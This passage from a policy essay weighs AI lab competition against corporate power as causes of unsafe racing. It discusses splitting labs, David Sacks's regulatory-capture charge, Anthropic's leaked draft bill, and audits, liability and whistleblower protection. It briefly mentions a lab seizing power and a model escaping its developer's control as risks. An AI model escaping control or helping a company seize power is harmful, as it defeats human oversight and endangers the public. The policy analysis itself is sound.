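The example assumes that six labs working at a given pace create the same total danger as three. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as an old one, the threshold for the prize share rises to 0.4, so a split is more likely to make each lab slow down, but the total danger at any given pace doubles. The model also assumes that every new lab has as much computing power as an old one. A court that divided a company would divide its chips and staff, which alone might make each half slower.

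At the other extreme, a single lab would have a hurdle of only 0.25 per cent, the same as under a common rule. Few critics of corporate power would accept a single lab, and Davidson and colleagues consider a project with no close rivals especially well placed to seize power. Altman and Brockman likewise say in OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

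The conflict is much weaker for remedies that leave the number of labs unchanged. Forcing Microsoft to sell its shares in OpenAI, for example, would make OpenAI less dependent on its supplier without creating another lab. Rules that let customers switch easily to a later model, or that require the winner to license its discoveries, would weaken both the eventual leader and the incentive to race. Someone who accepts both explanations should therefore try to reduce the value of winning before increasing the number of competitors.

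### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that suit it. In September 2026 he called the alarm about AI a political ploy by major players and suggested that the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). This is the weakest of his three arguments, because he offered no proof in his public remarks and many people who worry about AI have no connection with Anthropic.

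The first concerns costs. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks criticised a proposal to apply safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The leading models use about 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the rules would also cover smaller developers. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for a compliance department more easily than a start-up can.

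A better threshold could answer much of this objection. California reserves its strictest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei cited this exemption for smaller companies when Sacks made a similar accusation in 2025. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so the cheapest safeguards might have to apply to every developer.

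*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They do not need it for short delays. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

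Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent on the morning the delay was announced, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the claim that a company soon loses funding if it shows restraint. A company could still lose its position if it waited for a year while its rivals continued, and Sacks's question does not cover that case.

The best evidence of capture is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its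 developer's control. The bill would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft seemed to put business interests first and arguably made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim's fear that light rules will keep stronger rules from passing is nearly the opposite of Sacks's fear that heavy rules will keep small rivals out. Both outcomes would count as regulatory capture, but they call for different corrections.

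Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft put proposals from June into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that the company was still working out whether its newer ideas about pacing could become law. Mowshowitz answered that people treat a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

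Amodei's November plan is much stricter. It would allow the government to stop a training run even when no danger is imminent, and he wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. The change may respond to criticism or reflect the ideas Cimino said were not ready. Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of its motives than either essay. If the company is caught in a prisoner's dilemma, it should support a strong common rule even if that restricts its own models. If it mainly wants protection from other laws, the exceptions should reappear in the bill.

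Congress could soon have a chance to act on such proposals, since Democrats take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

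### Measures that both explanations support

Outside audits help with competitive pressure because a company is more likely to keep a limit if it can see that its rivals are keeping it too. They also help with corporate power because the company no longer judges itself. How well audits work depends heavily on who pays for them. Anthropic's draft bill would have let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client.

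In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI models are much harder to measure than pollution, but regulators could choose and pay AI auditors in the same way.

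Liability makes companies pay for harm to others, so it reduces the externality that both explanations rely on. It also applies to every competitor and gives injured people some power over the company. Amodei has said that following safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and there may be no survivors to bring a lawsuit.

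Whistleblower protection gives employees some independence from their managers and can help them expose secret breaches of a common rule. California's frontier AI law already includes it. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of fraud at large American companies found that employees exposed about 17 per cent of cases and auditors about 10 per cent. Protection is therefore a useful addition to audits, though it is still too new in AI to have much of a record.

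In the table, "Both" marks the levers that both explanations clearly support.

| Lever | Effect if competition is the cause | Effect if corporate power is the cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limit on the pace of AI | Slows all companies together | Helps if companies do not write the rules, but may protect the leaders | Large benefit in Gan's model; no government has tried it |
| Voluntary accord | Leaves the incentive to race | Leaves companies to police themselves | The 2026 Accord sets no limit on speed |
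| Restraint by one company | Rivals take its place | Can work if the company controls something scarce | Anthropic delayed training by six weeks; nobody has tried a long delay |
| Antitrust exemption for safety agreements | Permits a common slowdown, but members may cheat | May create a cartel | Mixed record in the car industry |
| Splitting frontier AI companies | Speeds up the race unless the prize shrinks | Gives customers and workers alternatives | Six labs need a prize share below about 0.18 in Gan's model |
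| Separating clouds from AI developers | Changes little unless more labs enter or the prize shrinks | Reduces dependence on the largest companies | Precedent in railways, none in AI |
| Public computing power | Adds a competitor if a public lab joins the race | Provides an alternative supplier | Apertus is usable, but public projects are small |
| Worker bargaining | Works if the contract covers all close rivals | Works if workers can stop production | Gains in Hollywood and at US ports |
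| Local control of data centres | Moves projects elsewhere | Gives residents a say over costs | Tucson's developer continued outside the city |
| Automation tax | Removes the extra automation that rivalry causes | Helps workers if they receive the revenue | Works in the layoff trap model; the European Parliament rejected a robot tax |
| **Both:** outside audits | Let rivals check one another's restraint | End companies' control over their own assessment | Independent payment made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat |
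| **Both:** liability | Makes carelessness costly for every competitor | Gives injured people a claim | Nearly $360 million in settlements for tenants; weak against catastrophes |
| **Both:** whistleblower protection | Exposes secret breaches of a common rule | Makes employees less dependent on managers | Employees exposed about 17% of the corporate frauds studied |
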